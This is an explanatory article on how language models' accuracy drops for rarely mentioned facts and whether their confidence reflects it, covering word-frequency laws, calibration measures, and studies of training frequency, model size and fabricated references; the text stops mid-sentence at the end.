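# How reliable language models are on common and rare facts, and whether their confidence shows the difference

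## Facts, training frequency and confidence: the terms needed

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer questions largely from patterns learned in training, and they are much more reliable about facts that appear often in their training text than about facts that appear only once or twice. When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it tends to state something plausible but false as fact, which researchers call a hallucination.

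Suppose a teacher preparing a quiz asks a model when the Berlin Wall fell, when the town hall in her village opened, and how to convert a binary number to decimal. Suppose the model replies, without hedging any of its answers, that the wall fell in 1989, that the town hall opened in 1874, and that she should add up the powers of two at each position where the binary number has a 1.

Many pages give the date of the wall, and many textbooks give the conversion rule. The teacher can also try the rule on a small case (101 is 4 + 1, so 5), because a method works even on numbers nobody has written down before. The town hall's date might appear on one parish website, or nowhere in the training text. It is also an arbitrary fact, meaning that nobody could work it out from other facts, and there are mathematical arguments that errors on arbitrary facts are hard to avoid when the facts are rare. Since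 1874 is a plausible year for a town hall to have opened, the answer looks fine whether or not it is correct.

Whether the model's confidence separates the 1989 from the 1874 depends on what "rare" and "confident" mean, and each word covers several things that can vary separately.

### How a model comes by a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to make each actual next token slightly more probable. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods, including supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding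 outputs that score well).

A language model learns facts in pretraining only by learning to predict text. "Canberra" becomes probable after "the capital of Australia is" because the training text often continues that way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, explains that the average adjustment a fact makes to the model is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later adjustments from common material often overwrite the few that a rare fact gets. It also describes a second pressure against rare facts, which is that a model can often score better in training by predicting a typical continuation than by predicting the true one. This is roughly how a model comes to give a typical year for a town hall instead of the correct one.

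### Why most facts are rare

Word frequencies are very uneven. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of all words and "of", the second most common, slightly over 3.5%. Under Zipf's law, the r-th most common word appears about C / r^α times, where C is a constant and α is usually close to 1. If α is exactly 1, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common. This relationship is a power law, and *Zipf's law revisited* (Linders and Louwerse, 2022) lists other examples, including visits to web pages and the populations of cities.

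Why Zipf's law holds is less settled. Zipf explained it by least effort. Speakers would like to use few words, hearers would like a separate word for everything, and the skewed distribution is the compromise. For facts, it seems more natural to suppose that attention attracts more attention. Someone whom many people have written about gets written about again, because readers know the name and writers copy from earlier writers. Growth in proportion to existing size produces this kind of distribution. The law fits only roughly. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 texts, and a pure power law fitted only somewhat more than 40% of them. Only the lopsidedness matters here, and it doesn't depend on the exact formula.

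In a made-up example, a million facts are ranked by how often they appear, and the fact at rank r appears 1,000,000 / r times. The most common fact then appears a million times and the last one once, for a total of about 14.4 million mentions. The top 1,000 facts account for 52% of these mentions, and the bottom 900,000, each with fewer than ten, account for 16%. These rarely mentioned facts are called the long tail. They would make up about 90% of a random sample of facts but only about 16% of a random sample of mentions. A test built from a database of facts will therefore look much harder than one built from what people commonly write about.

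Real counts look similar. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the entities (named things such as people, places and films) throughout English Wikipedia. Roughly 4.3 million entities had at least one link pointing to them. Of these, about 3.2 million had ten links or fewer, and only 13,000 had more than a thousand.

If facts behave like words, collecting more text won't eliminate rare facts, because it also brings in new ones. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) discusses Heaps' law alongside Zipf's law. Under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text of length N grows roughly as N^β, with β between 0.4 and 0.7. At β = 0.5, doubling the text adds about 41% more distinct words, many of them rare.

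### The subject, the answer and the two together

Training frequency means how often a fact, or the things it concerns, appears in the text a model was trained on. For a question like "In which city was this basketball player born?", one could count at least three things: mentions of the player, mentions of the city, and documents that mention both. These counts can differ widely. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) put such questions to ChatGPT. Among the questions it got wrong, the median player had Wikipedia pages in 7 languages and the median birthplace had pages in 75, but the median number of Wikipedia documents containing both was 1.

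Support, the evidence in the training text for one particular fact, is what matters for this subject, and the joint count comes closest to measuring it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used the word in roughly this sense in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, for the documents associated with a question. The joint count only approximates support, since a page may mention a player and Chicago for a reason other than the fact in question, such as his having played there.

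A fact about a familiar subject can still have little support in the training data, such as the name of a famous composer's landlord. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that only 52% of sampled answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, were factually correct even for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views.

Counting mentions is also hard. A plain text search for "Buffalo" counts both the city and the football team, and it misses pronouns and phrases like "the team", so Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention.

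### Popularity as a stand-in

Most developers don't release their training text, so outsiders can't count how often anything appears in it. Even when the text is open, counting takes a lot of computing. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, needed seven days on 16 large machines to index the 7.4 trillion tokens behind the open OLMo models. So researchers usually use popularity instead, which is a public measure of how well known a thing is, such as Wikipedia page views, links or citation counts.

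There is a decent case for using page views as a stand-in for training frequency. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with true training counts for 2,000 entities and found a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models gives to the name itself, and found an average correlation of 0.70.

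Among the 1,000 least-mentioned entities in Mozafari and colleagues' set, the correlation between page views and mentions in the training text fell to 0.10, compared with 0.41 among the 1,000 most-mentioned. Some of the drop from the overall figure comes from how they chose the entities. They picked from the two extremes, so the overall figure mostly reflects the difference between famous and obscure entities, and any correlation shrinks within a narrow band. Still, at 0.10, page views are almost no help in predicting which of two obscure entities the training text mentions more often.

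Two studies that both sort by "popularity" may sort quite differently if they measure it in different ways. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.29 between how often entities occur in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and how often they occur in Dolma, the training text of the OLMo models. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the number of recorded facts pointing to an entity and its page views.

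Page views can also mislead because they can jump after the training text was collected, as in Mozafari and colleagues' example of Greenland. A deeper limitation is that they measure how popular a thing is, not how much support a particular fact about it has. For example, the composer's page views don't show how much support there is for the fact about the landlord.

### Four kinds of confidence

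Token probability is the probability the model assigns to each piece of the text it produces. For an answer of several tokens, researchers multiply the probabilities, and often take the geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. This number exists for every answer, whether or not anyone asks for it, but it can change greatly with the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held models' answers fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A low value also doesn't necessarily mean the model is ignorant, because a request like "name a prime number" spreads the probability over many correct answers.

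Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, as a number or in words. A typical prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that either can be well calibrated while the other is not.

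Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies in ten give 1874, agreement is 80%. Replies that differ only in wording should count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), therefore groups the replies by meaning and then measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. It is zero when all replies mean the same thing. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges.

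Confidence can also refer to the tone of the prose, including hedges, flat assertions and the occasional "I don't know" (declining to answer is called abstention). Most people can judge confidence only by tone, because they see the text and not the probabilities behind it. In the quiz example, the tone was the same for all three answers. Asking the town hall question ten times might have produced six different years, but the teacher asked only once and so would not have seen the variation.

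### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that of all the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. Confidence above accuracy is overconfidence, and confidence below it is underconfidence. The usual summary number is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (often ten bins of equal width), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

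ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

As a hypothetical example, a model might report 80% confidence in every answer but get 95% of common facts right and 30% of rare ones.

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 1,000 | 80% | 950 | 95% | −15 points (underconfident) | 0.15 |
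| Rare facts | 300 | 80% | 90 | 30% | +50 points (overconfident) | 0.50 |
| All together | 1,300 | 80% | 1,040 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The model in the bottom row is perfectly calibrated by the standard measure, but its confidence is wrong on common facts and badly wrong on rare ones. The two errors cancel because all the answers are in the same bin, and they cancel only for this mix of questions. With 500 questions of each kind, the same model's accuracy drops to 62.5% and its ECE rises to 0.175.

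The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant confidence of 80% produces only ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

A second imaginary model gives the same answers but reports 95% confidence on common facts and 30% on rare ones. Its ECE is also 0, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score, to give 75% and 10%, raises the ECE to 0.20 but leaves the AUROC at 0.86, because the answers are still ranked in the same order by confidence. So a model can have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

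The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is sensitive to both, and lower is better. It is 0.16 for the constant 80% and 0.085 for the model that reports 95% and 30%. But because it is one number for the whole test, it can't show whether confidence stays flat while support falls. That requires comparing confidence with accuracy separately for common and rare facts, as the first two rows of the table do.

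## Studies that compare accuracy with how common a fact is

In late 2022, two groups independently measured how far accuracy falls as facts get rarer, which we need to know before we can judge whether confidence stays flat. One group measured how common a fact is by counting documents in the training text, and the other used Wikipedia page views.

### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that could have taught a model the answer to a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used entity linking, in which software tags every mention of a named thing with an identifier from a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" get the same tag. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine, and recorded which documents mention each entity. The count for the Dante question is the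 number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

The counts are rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 quiz questions. About 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. So a count of 100 probably includes about 33 documents that state the fact. The researchers also excluded every question with a count of zero because they assumed the linker had failed, so the study doesn't cover facts that are missing from the training text.

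Although these counts are noisy, accuracy clearly rises with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of the quiz questions correctly when around ten documents were relevant, and over 55% when around ten thousand were. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. The GPT-Neo models, which learned from a different collection of text, showed the same trend.

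Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves and are, if anything, easier for anyone who has the relevant text. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The GPT-Neo models also did better on questions with fewer documents when the researchers gave them the right paragraph.

Accuracy also correlates with the number of documents that mention Dante, and with the number that mention Florence. But both correlations disappear among questions where the two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. They seem to exist only because well-known things appear together more often. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on support for the particular fact.

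*NanoKnow* (2026) describes a stricter count, which includes a document only if a language model has verified that it contains the answer. Accuracy still generally rose with the count in nanochat, a family of small open models. The exception was the d20 model, possibly because it was too small to memorise much.

### Retraining a model without the documents

These findings are correlational, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. Then they sorted the quiz questions into bands by document count, picked 100 from each band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained the model from scratch. This removed about 30% of C4, because well-known pairs of entities appear together in many web documents.

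The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

Because the questions stayed the same while the training text changed, the result is fairly strong evidence that training on the relevant documents makes the model more accurate. But deleting nearly a third of the text also removed a lot of other material about the same people and places, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers partly addressed this by scoring only the questions whose documents they had deleted. The experiment is also more informative about common facts than rare ones, because accuracy on rare facts was already low.

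Another crawl of the web probably wouldn't help much with rare facts, because it would mostly add documents about facts that already have plenty. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that quiz facts with many documents in one tend to have many in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Page views, and a rule for when to search

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tried to predict a model's accuracy from the question alone, because someone asking a question usually doesn't know the answer and so can't count the documents that contain it. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata facts covering 16 types of relationship, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject.

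GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models tested, answered 35% correctly. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of relationship. For GPT-3, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and answering correctly was roughly 0.4, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. For the smallest models, it was about 0.1.

A model can guess correctly about an obscure thing without having learned anything about it, so a test with many guessable answers will understate how much knowledge drops for less popular subjects. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and had no clear relation to popularity, because the name often indicates the country. When asked for a colour, models often answered red.

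Mallen and colleagues then added a search program, which found the Wikipedia paragraph that best matched each question and placed it before the question. The results for GPT-3 with one such program were as follows.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

Searching every time therefore raises accuracy from 34% to 41%. A system that always picked the better of the two answers would reach 51%. Where searching turned a right answer into a wrong one (the top right cell), the cause was usually a bad search. The retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer in only 14% of those cases, compared with 88% of the cases where searching corrected a wrong answer.

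They used questions with known answers to find the popularity threshold that gave the best accuracy for each type of relationship. The system searches below the threshold, and the model answers from memory above it. The best version reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points more than the best method without a threshold, and the approach cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half. Models under 10 billion parameters benefited much less, because answering from memory was so rarely better than searching that the best thresholds had them search almost every time.

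The rule's weakness is that it uses only the subject's popularity and the type of relationship. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) instead counted how often a subject and a relationship occur together. They found that models retain the popular relationships of less common subjects quite well, but have trouble when the subject and relationship rarely appear together. This finding fits the deletion experiment and the joint counts better than subject popularity does. They also built a system that decides when to search, using the frequencies of both the subject and the relationship.

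Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, extended the popularity approach to about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general topics. They ranked items from most to least popular and divided them into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. More than 99.9% of the film titles were in the tail. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions.

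Models could also reply "unsure" in this test. Sun and colleagues define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, so a model can lower its rate by answering fewer of them. GPT-4 attempted far fewer of the obscure questions in the tail, and its hallucination rate fell from 23.3% in the head to 15.9% in the tail, even though the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 37% to 46%. Llama 2 70B, an open model, replied "unsure" much less often than GPT-4 as questions got harder, and its hallucination rate rose from 30.3% to 38.6%.

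### Whether larger models close the gap

The early studies differ on the effect of model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose slowly, in a nearly perfect straight line with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match humans who had the text in front of them. Their introduction gives 10^15 parameters for competitive accuracy, a thousand times fewer, so neither estimate is very reliable. But both are far larger than any model built so far.

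Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did almost no better on the least popular facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. They suspected that earlier studies had found larger gains because their questions were mostly about popular things. Guessing may also have narrowed the gap, since it raises small models' scores above zero. Sun and colleagues found that the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA did slightly better than the 65-billion-parameter version.

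More recent evidence suggests that accuracy improves steadily with model size. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about arbitrary facts, such as the year an institution was founded, at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Part of this trend results from how Li selected the questions, dropping any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

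Li found no detectable improvement over time in how many facts models of the same size know. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the estimated change was about 0.1 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is surprising because small models have become much better at reasoning. Better training methods seem to fit more skills into a model of a given size, but not more arbitrary facts. If that is right, models get rare facts wrong partly because they lack the space to store them.

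### One formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into a single equation, which none of the studies above did. They used scholarly references, which are convenient because each contains many arbitrary details that one can look up. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from broad ones such as "education" to the narrowest, "school dropout prevention in rural areas". The models returned 8,913 references.

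The researchers used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training data. OpenAlex lists about 1,200,000 works on climate change and 32 on the rural dropout topic.

A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. A matching field counts +1, a contradicted field counts −1, and a field the program can't confirm counts 0. The weighted average is the authenticity score, with negative averages set to 0. For example, suppose a reference has the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and lists no identifier. With weights of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 for the correct fields and 0.15 for the year, it scores (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. The researchers multiplied the authenticity score by a relevance score of 1, 0.5 or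 0, which another language model assigned, and called the result "quality".

They fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Its S-shaped curve rises from near 0 when x is very negative to near 1 when x is large, and equals 0.5 when x is 0.

P has to be in billions of parameters. If one enters 70,000,000,000 for a 70-billion model, the formula gives a quality of almost exactly 1 on every topic, and it does the same for a 1-billion model, which is absurd. With P = 70 and the climate change topic, the sum inside the brackets is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, and σ(0.34) is 0.58. The same calculation for two sizes and two topics gives:

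| Model size | Topic with 1,200,000 works | Topic with 32 works |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By the formula, a 70-billion-parameter model should reach a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, and a 405-billion-parameter model should reach it on topics with about 780. Making a model ten times larger has the same effect as making the topic about 1,650 times more common.

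That last comparison probably understates the effect of frequency. S is the number of papers on a whole topic, and a new paper on climate change mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. So when a topic has a thousand times more papers, each paper doesn't get a thousand times more mentions. Smith and colleagues allow for this in their derivation but can't measure it.

The number of acceptable answers also complicates S. A model asked for ten references on education can choose the ten most famous of almost six million works, while a model asked about rural dropout prevention may have only a few dozen. Some of the drop on narrow topics may therefore come from having fewer right answers to choose from, even if each individual paper is no more obscure. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes the effects of obscurity and the number of right answers.

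#### How well the formula fits

The fit uses 16 of the 38 models, all of known size and all dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Together they provide 3,661 references and 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42.1% of the variance in quality, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points, for a total of about 60%.

These shares depend on what the researchers chose to test. Their models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest produce almost nothing usable, so size was bound to matter a lot. Among models of similar size, topic frequency would account for a larger share of what the formula explains.

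The other 40% is large. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.45 over the same topics, although the formula necessarily gives them the same score. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05. Training data and methods evidently matter too. This is slightly at odds with Li's finding of no progress over time, but both can be true if training methods differ between developers without steadily improving how well models store facts.

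DeepSeek V4 Pro wasn't among the 16 models, so it provides a rough check of the formula. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The formula predicts a score of 0.91 on climate change, and the model scored 0.90. On rural dropout prevention, the formula predicts 0.56 and the model scored 0.43, though each of the model's scores is based on at most ten references.

Quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models, and the median rank correlation across all 38 was 0.55. The exception was Grok 3, at −0.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro's correlation was only 0.02, despite the large difference between its two extreme topics. Smith and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's low correlation to a ceiling effect, since the model gets nearly everything right on most topics. That explanation works less well for Grok 3, whose quality averaged 0.69.

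They also used the formula to estimate how large a model would have to be to score 0.90 on the 32-work topic, and got about 50 trillion parameters. The published constants give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains only a couple of trillion of the difference. The discrepancy matters little, because lowering the size coefficient by one standard error (0.09) raises the estimate from 33 trillion to about 65 trillion, and a model of any of these sizes would be at least eighty times larger than the largest in the fit.

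#### From templates to real papers

Smith and colleagues describe three regimes along the curve. In the lowest, which they call the floor, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, 22 of them verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of its 236 references, and it had a "Smith" in all 24 topics.

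In the middle range, reference quality rises with both model size and frequency. Many references in this range are partly right, often naming a real paper but giving the wrong year or journal. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B and 72% of those from the 405B version, while the share it couldn't verify at all fell from 42% to 13%. Gains level off at the top, where Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85.

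The smooth rise is an average over many references, so it can't show whether a model learns a given fact gradually or all at once.

Smith and colleagues propose superposition as an explanation. This is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has separate directions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. Frequent concepts leave a stronger signal, and larger networks have less interference. This leads naturally to a formula that adds log P and log S, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations could produce the same curve. Their explanation also assumes that a wrong reference is a sign of weak storage, whereas Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that frontier models encode nearly all facts but fail to recall many of them.

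#### Larger models recall less-cited papers

The study's citation counts avoid some of the problems with S because they are for individual papers. Smith and colleagues looked up how often each paper that the models referenced correctly had been cited. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model, and 589 for a version of that larger model with further training. Across ten models, the median fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in size.

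So the small models recall the classics, and the larger ones also recall some less famous papers. Some of the decline in median citations may arise because larger models succeed more often on narrow topics, where even the leading papers have fewer citations. That would still mean larger models recall more of the less-cited papers. About 10% of the references had no confident match in OpenAlex. Those were probably obscure papers, so the true medians are likely somewhat lower.

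#### How far to trust it

Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the program that graded the models, so he has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four authors evaluated the program without him, and the group released the data for the open models. In a check of 288 references against human judgment, SourceVerify never passed a fabricated one. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 17 references, all to real papers that it failed to confirm, and each reference contained at least one mistake. The scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. However, if the program misses obscure papers more often than famous ones, the drop on narrow topics would look steeper than it is.

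The study's design has bigger limits. The researchers had no access to any model's training text, so S is a guess at what that text contained. They changed nothing in training, so the results are correlational, and the evidence for causation still comes from experiments like the 2022 deletion run. They also tested only one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. Scholarly references may be unusually common in training text, and the constants 1.48, 0.46 and −5.19 can't be assumed to apply to birthdays or river lengths. The general shape seems more likely to carry over, since the document counts and PopQA show similar patterns for quite different facts.

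The S-shaped curve may also explain the earlier disagreement about model size. A larger model gains a lot on the slope of the curve but almost nothing on its flat bottom. The least popular PopQA questions may have been on that flat bottom for the models of 2022.

### Long answers

Most people ask assistants for more than a one-word answer. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three language models write freely about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They split each category into head, torso and tail by page views, much as Sun and colleagues had. Among the rivers, the head includes the Yangtze and the tail includes the River Yare in England.

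A language model split each answer into single statements, usually 25 to 30, and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score, factual precision, is the share of statements that the evidence supports. The researchers scored the answers once using only the Wikipedia page on the answer's subject, and again after adding pages from a Wikipedia search. The table gives the English results for GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B.

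| | Head, own page | Tail, own page | Head, with search | Tail, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, cars | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Precision is lower in the tail in every row, whichever evidence the checker used. But for GPT-5, adding the search pages cuts the gap between head and tail nearly in half. One reason is that obscure things have short Wikipedia pages, so a true statement about a small river can count as unsupported because the river's page doesn't mention it. However, the head scores fell when the researchers added the search pages, even though extra evidence shouldn't make a supported statement unsupported. The additional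 text probably caused the checker, a small Llama model, to make mistakes. The true gap for GPT-5 is therefore hard to determine, although it is unlikely to be zero.

The scores were even lower in Chinese, but the automatic checking was also less accurate. On Chinese translations of statements that people had already judged, the automatic scores were almost 8 points lower than the human ones.

Braslavski and colleagues checked answers about river lengths without a language model as judge, by extracting the length from each answer and comparing it with Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, and Llama's was 84 km and 223 km. The errors grew even though the obscure rivers are generally shorter. GPT-5's average percentage error was 10% for head rivers, 4% for torso rivers and 17% for tail rivers, while Llama's was 63% for tail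 rivers. Mistakes in Wikidata can distort these percentages. For example, it listed the Chicago River at 1.6 miles when Wikipedia had 156, and one such entry could add almost 20 percentage points to an average over 500 rivers.

The models wrote almost as much about the obscure rivers as about the famous ones. GPT-5's answers contained about 30 separate statements for a famous river and 27 for an obscure one. Based on the scores from each river's own page, about 8 of the 30 statements about a famous river lacked support, compared with about 14 of the 27 about an obscure one.

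## Training experiments that control how often a fact is seen

Studies that count how often a fact is mentioned compare facts that also differ in many other ways. A famous person's birthplace appears in many documents, in many different wordings, in quizzes, and beside much other text about the same person. Any of these could explain why models get it right. Kandpal and colleagues came closer to showing the cause by retraining a model, but they removed nearly a third of the training text to do so.

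Researchers can control how often a fact appears in training by inventing it. For example, they can make up thousands of people and give each one a random birthday. No web page mentions these people, so the researchers decide how often each one appears. Each appearance of a fact in training is called an exposure.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained a model with 42.5 million parameters on a billion tokens, made up of web text and biographies of 20,000 invented people. They divided the people into nine equal groups, which the model saw 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Names and attributes were random, so the groups differed only in how often the model saw them. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. In this setting, at least, frequency clearly causes the difference in accuracy.

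They were mainly interested in cheaper training that uses 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall (1.3 times if both models used 16-bit arithmetic during the test). Yet its validation loss, the prediction error on held-out text that developers usually watch, was only 2% worse. This loss is an average over tokens, so rare facts hardly affect it, and a developer could make a model worse at rare facts without noticing.

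### Storing a fact and being able to answer with it

The method comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. One biography describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications at MIT.

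Researchers trained models on biographies of a group of people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the group, and then asked the same questions about the other half. The models could answer these questions only by using what they had learned from the biographies.

When each person had a single fixed biography, the models memorised the text but could barely answer questions about it. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 9.7%. With five biographies per person, each in different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose above 96.6%. Larger models and longer training didn't fix the low accuracy with single biographies.

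Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to where the model stores the information. When the model was trained on varied biographies of a person, they could read the person's attributes from its internal state at the person's name. With a single biography, the information was spread over the other words of the text, so the model didn't retrieve it when a question contained only the name. Including varied biographies for some people, called "celebrities" in the paper, also raised accuracy on people who had only one biography.

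A model therefore probably learns less from ten copies of one parish web page than from ten separate accounts of the same town hall. This also puts rare facts at a disadvantage, because few people have written about them. But the 9.7% likely exaggerates the problem for real models. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the main training instead of saving them for later, accuracy with single biographies was 86.6%, and web text also contains plenty of questions and answers.

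### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored knowledge in bits. Choosing one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so one person takes

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

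The city of work adds no information, because it follows from the employer. A model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names are in use, which takes about log₂(160,000,000 / N) bits per person for N people.

Models with up to half a billion parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each person, and about 1 bit after 100. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store about 200 million bits after 1,000 exposures. In a set of 3.8 million people, each person takes 53 bits, including 5.4 for the name, so the model could hold roughly the whole set (200 million / 53 ≈ 3.8 million).

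At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, although they base this on a word count and a guess about bits per word. If their estimate is even roughly right, large models don't miss rare facts simply because they lack room to store them.

Storage fell sharply when the researchers added low-value text, which they call junk. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures. More exposures made up for most of the loss. The same estimate for a 100-million-parameter model gives:

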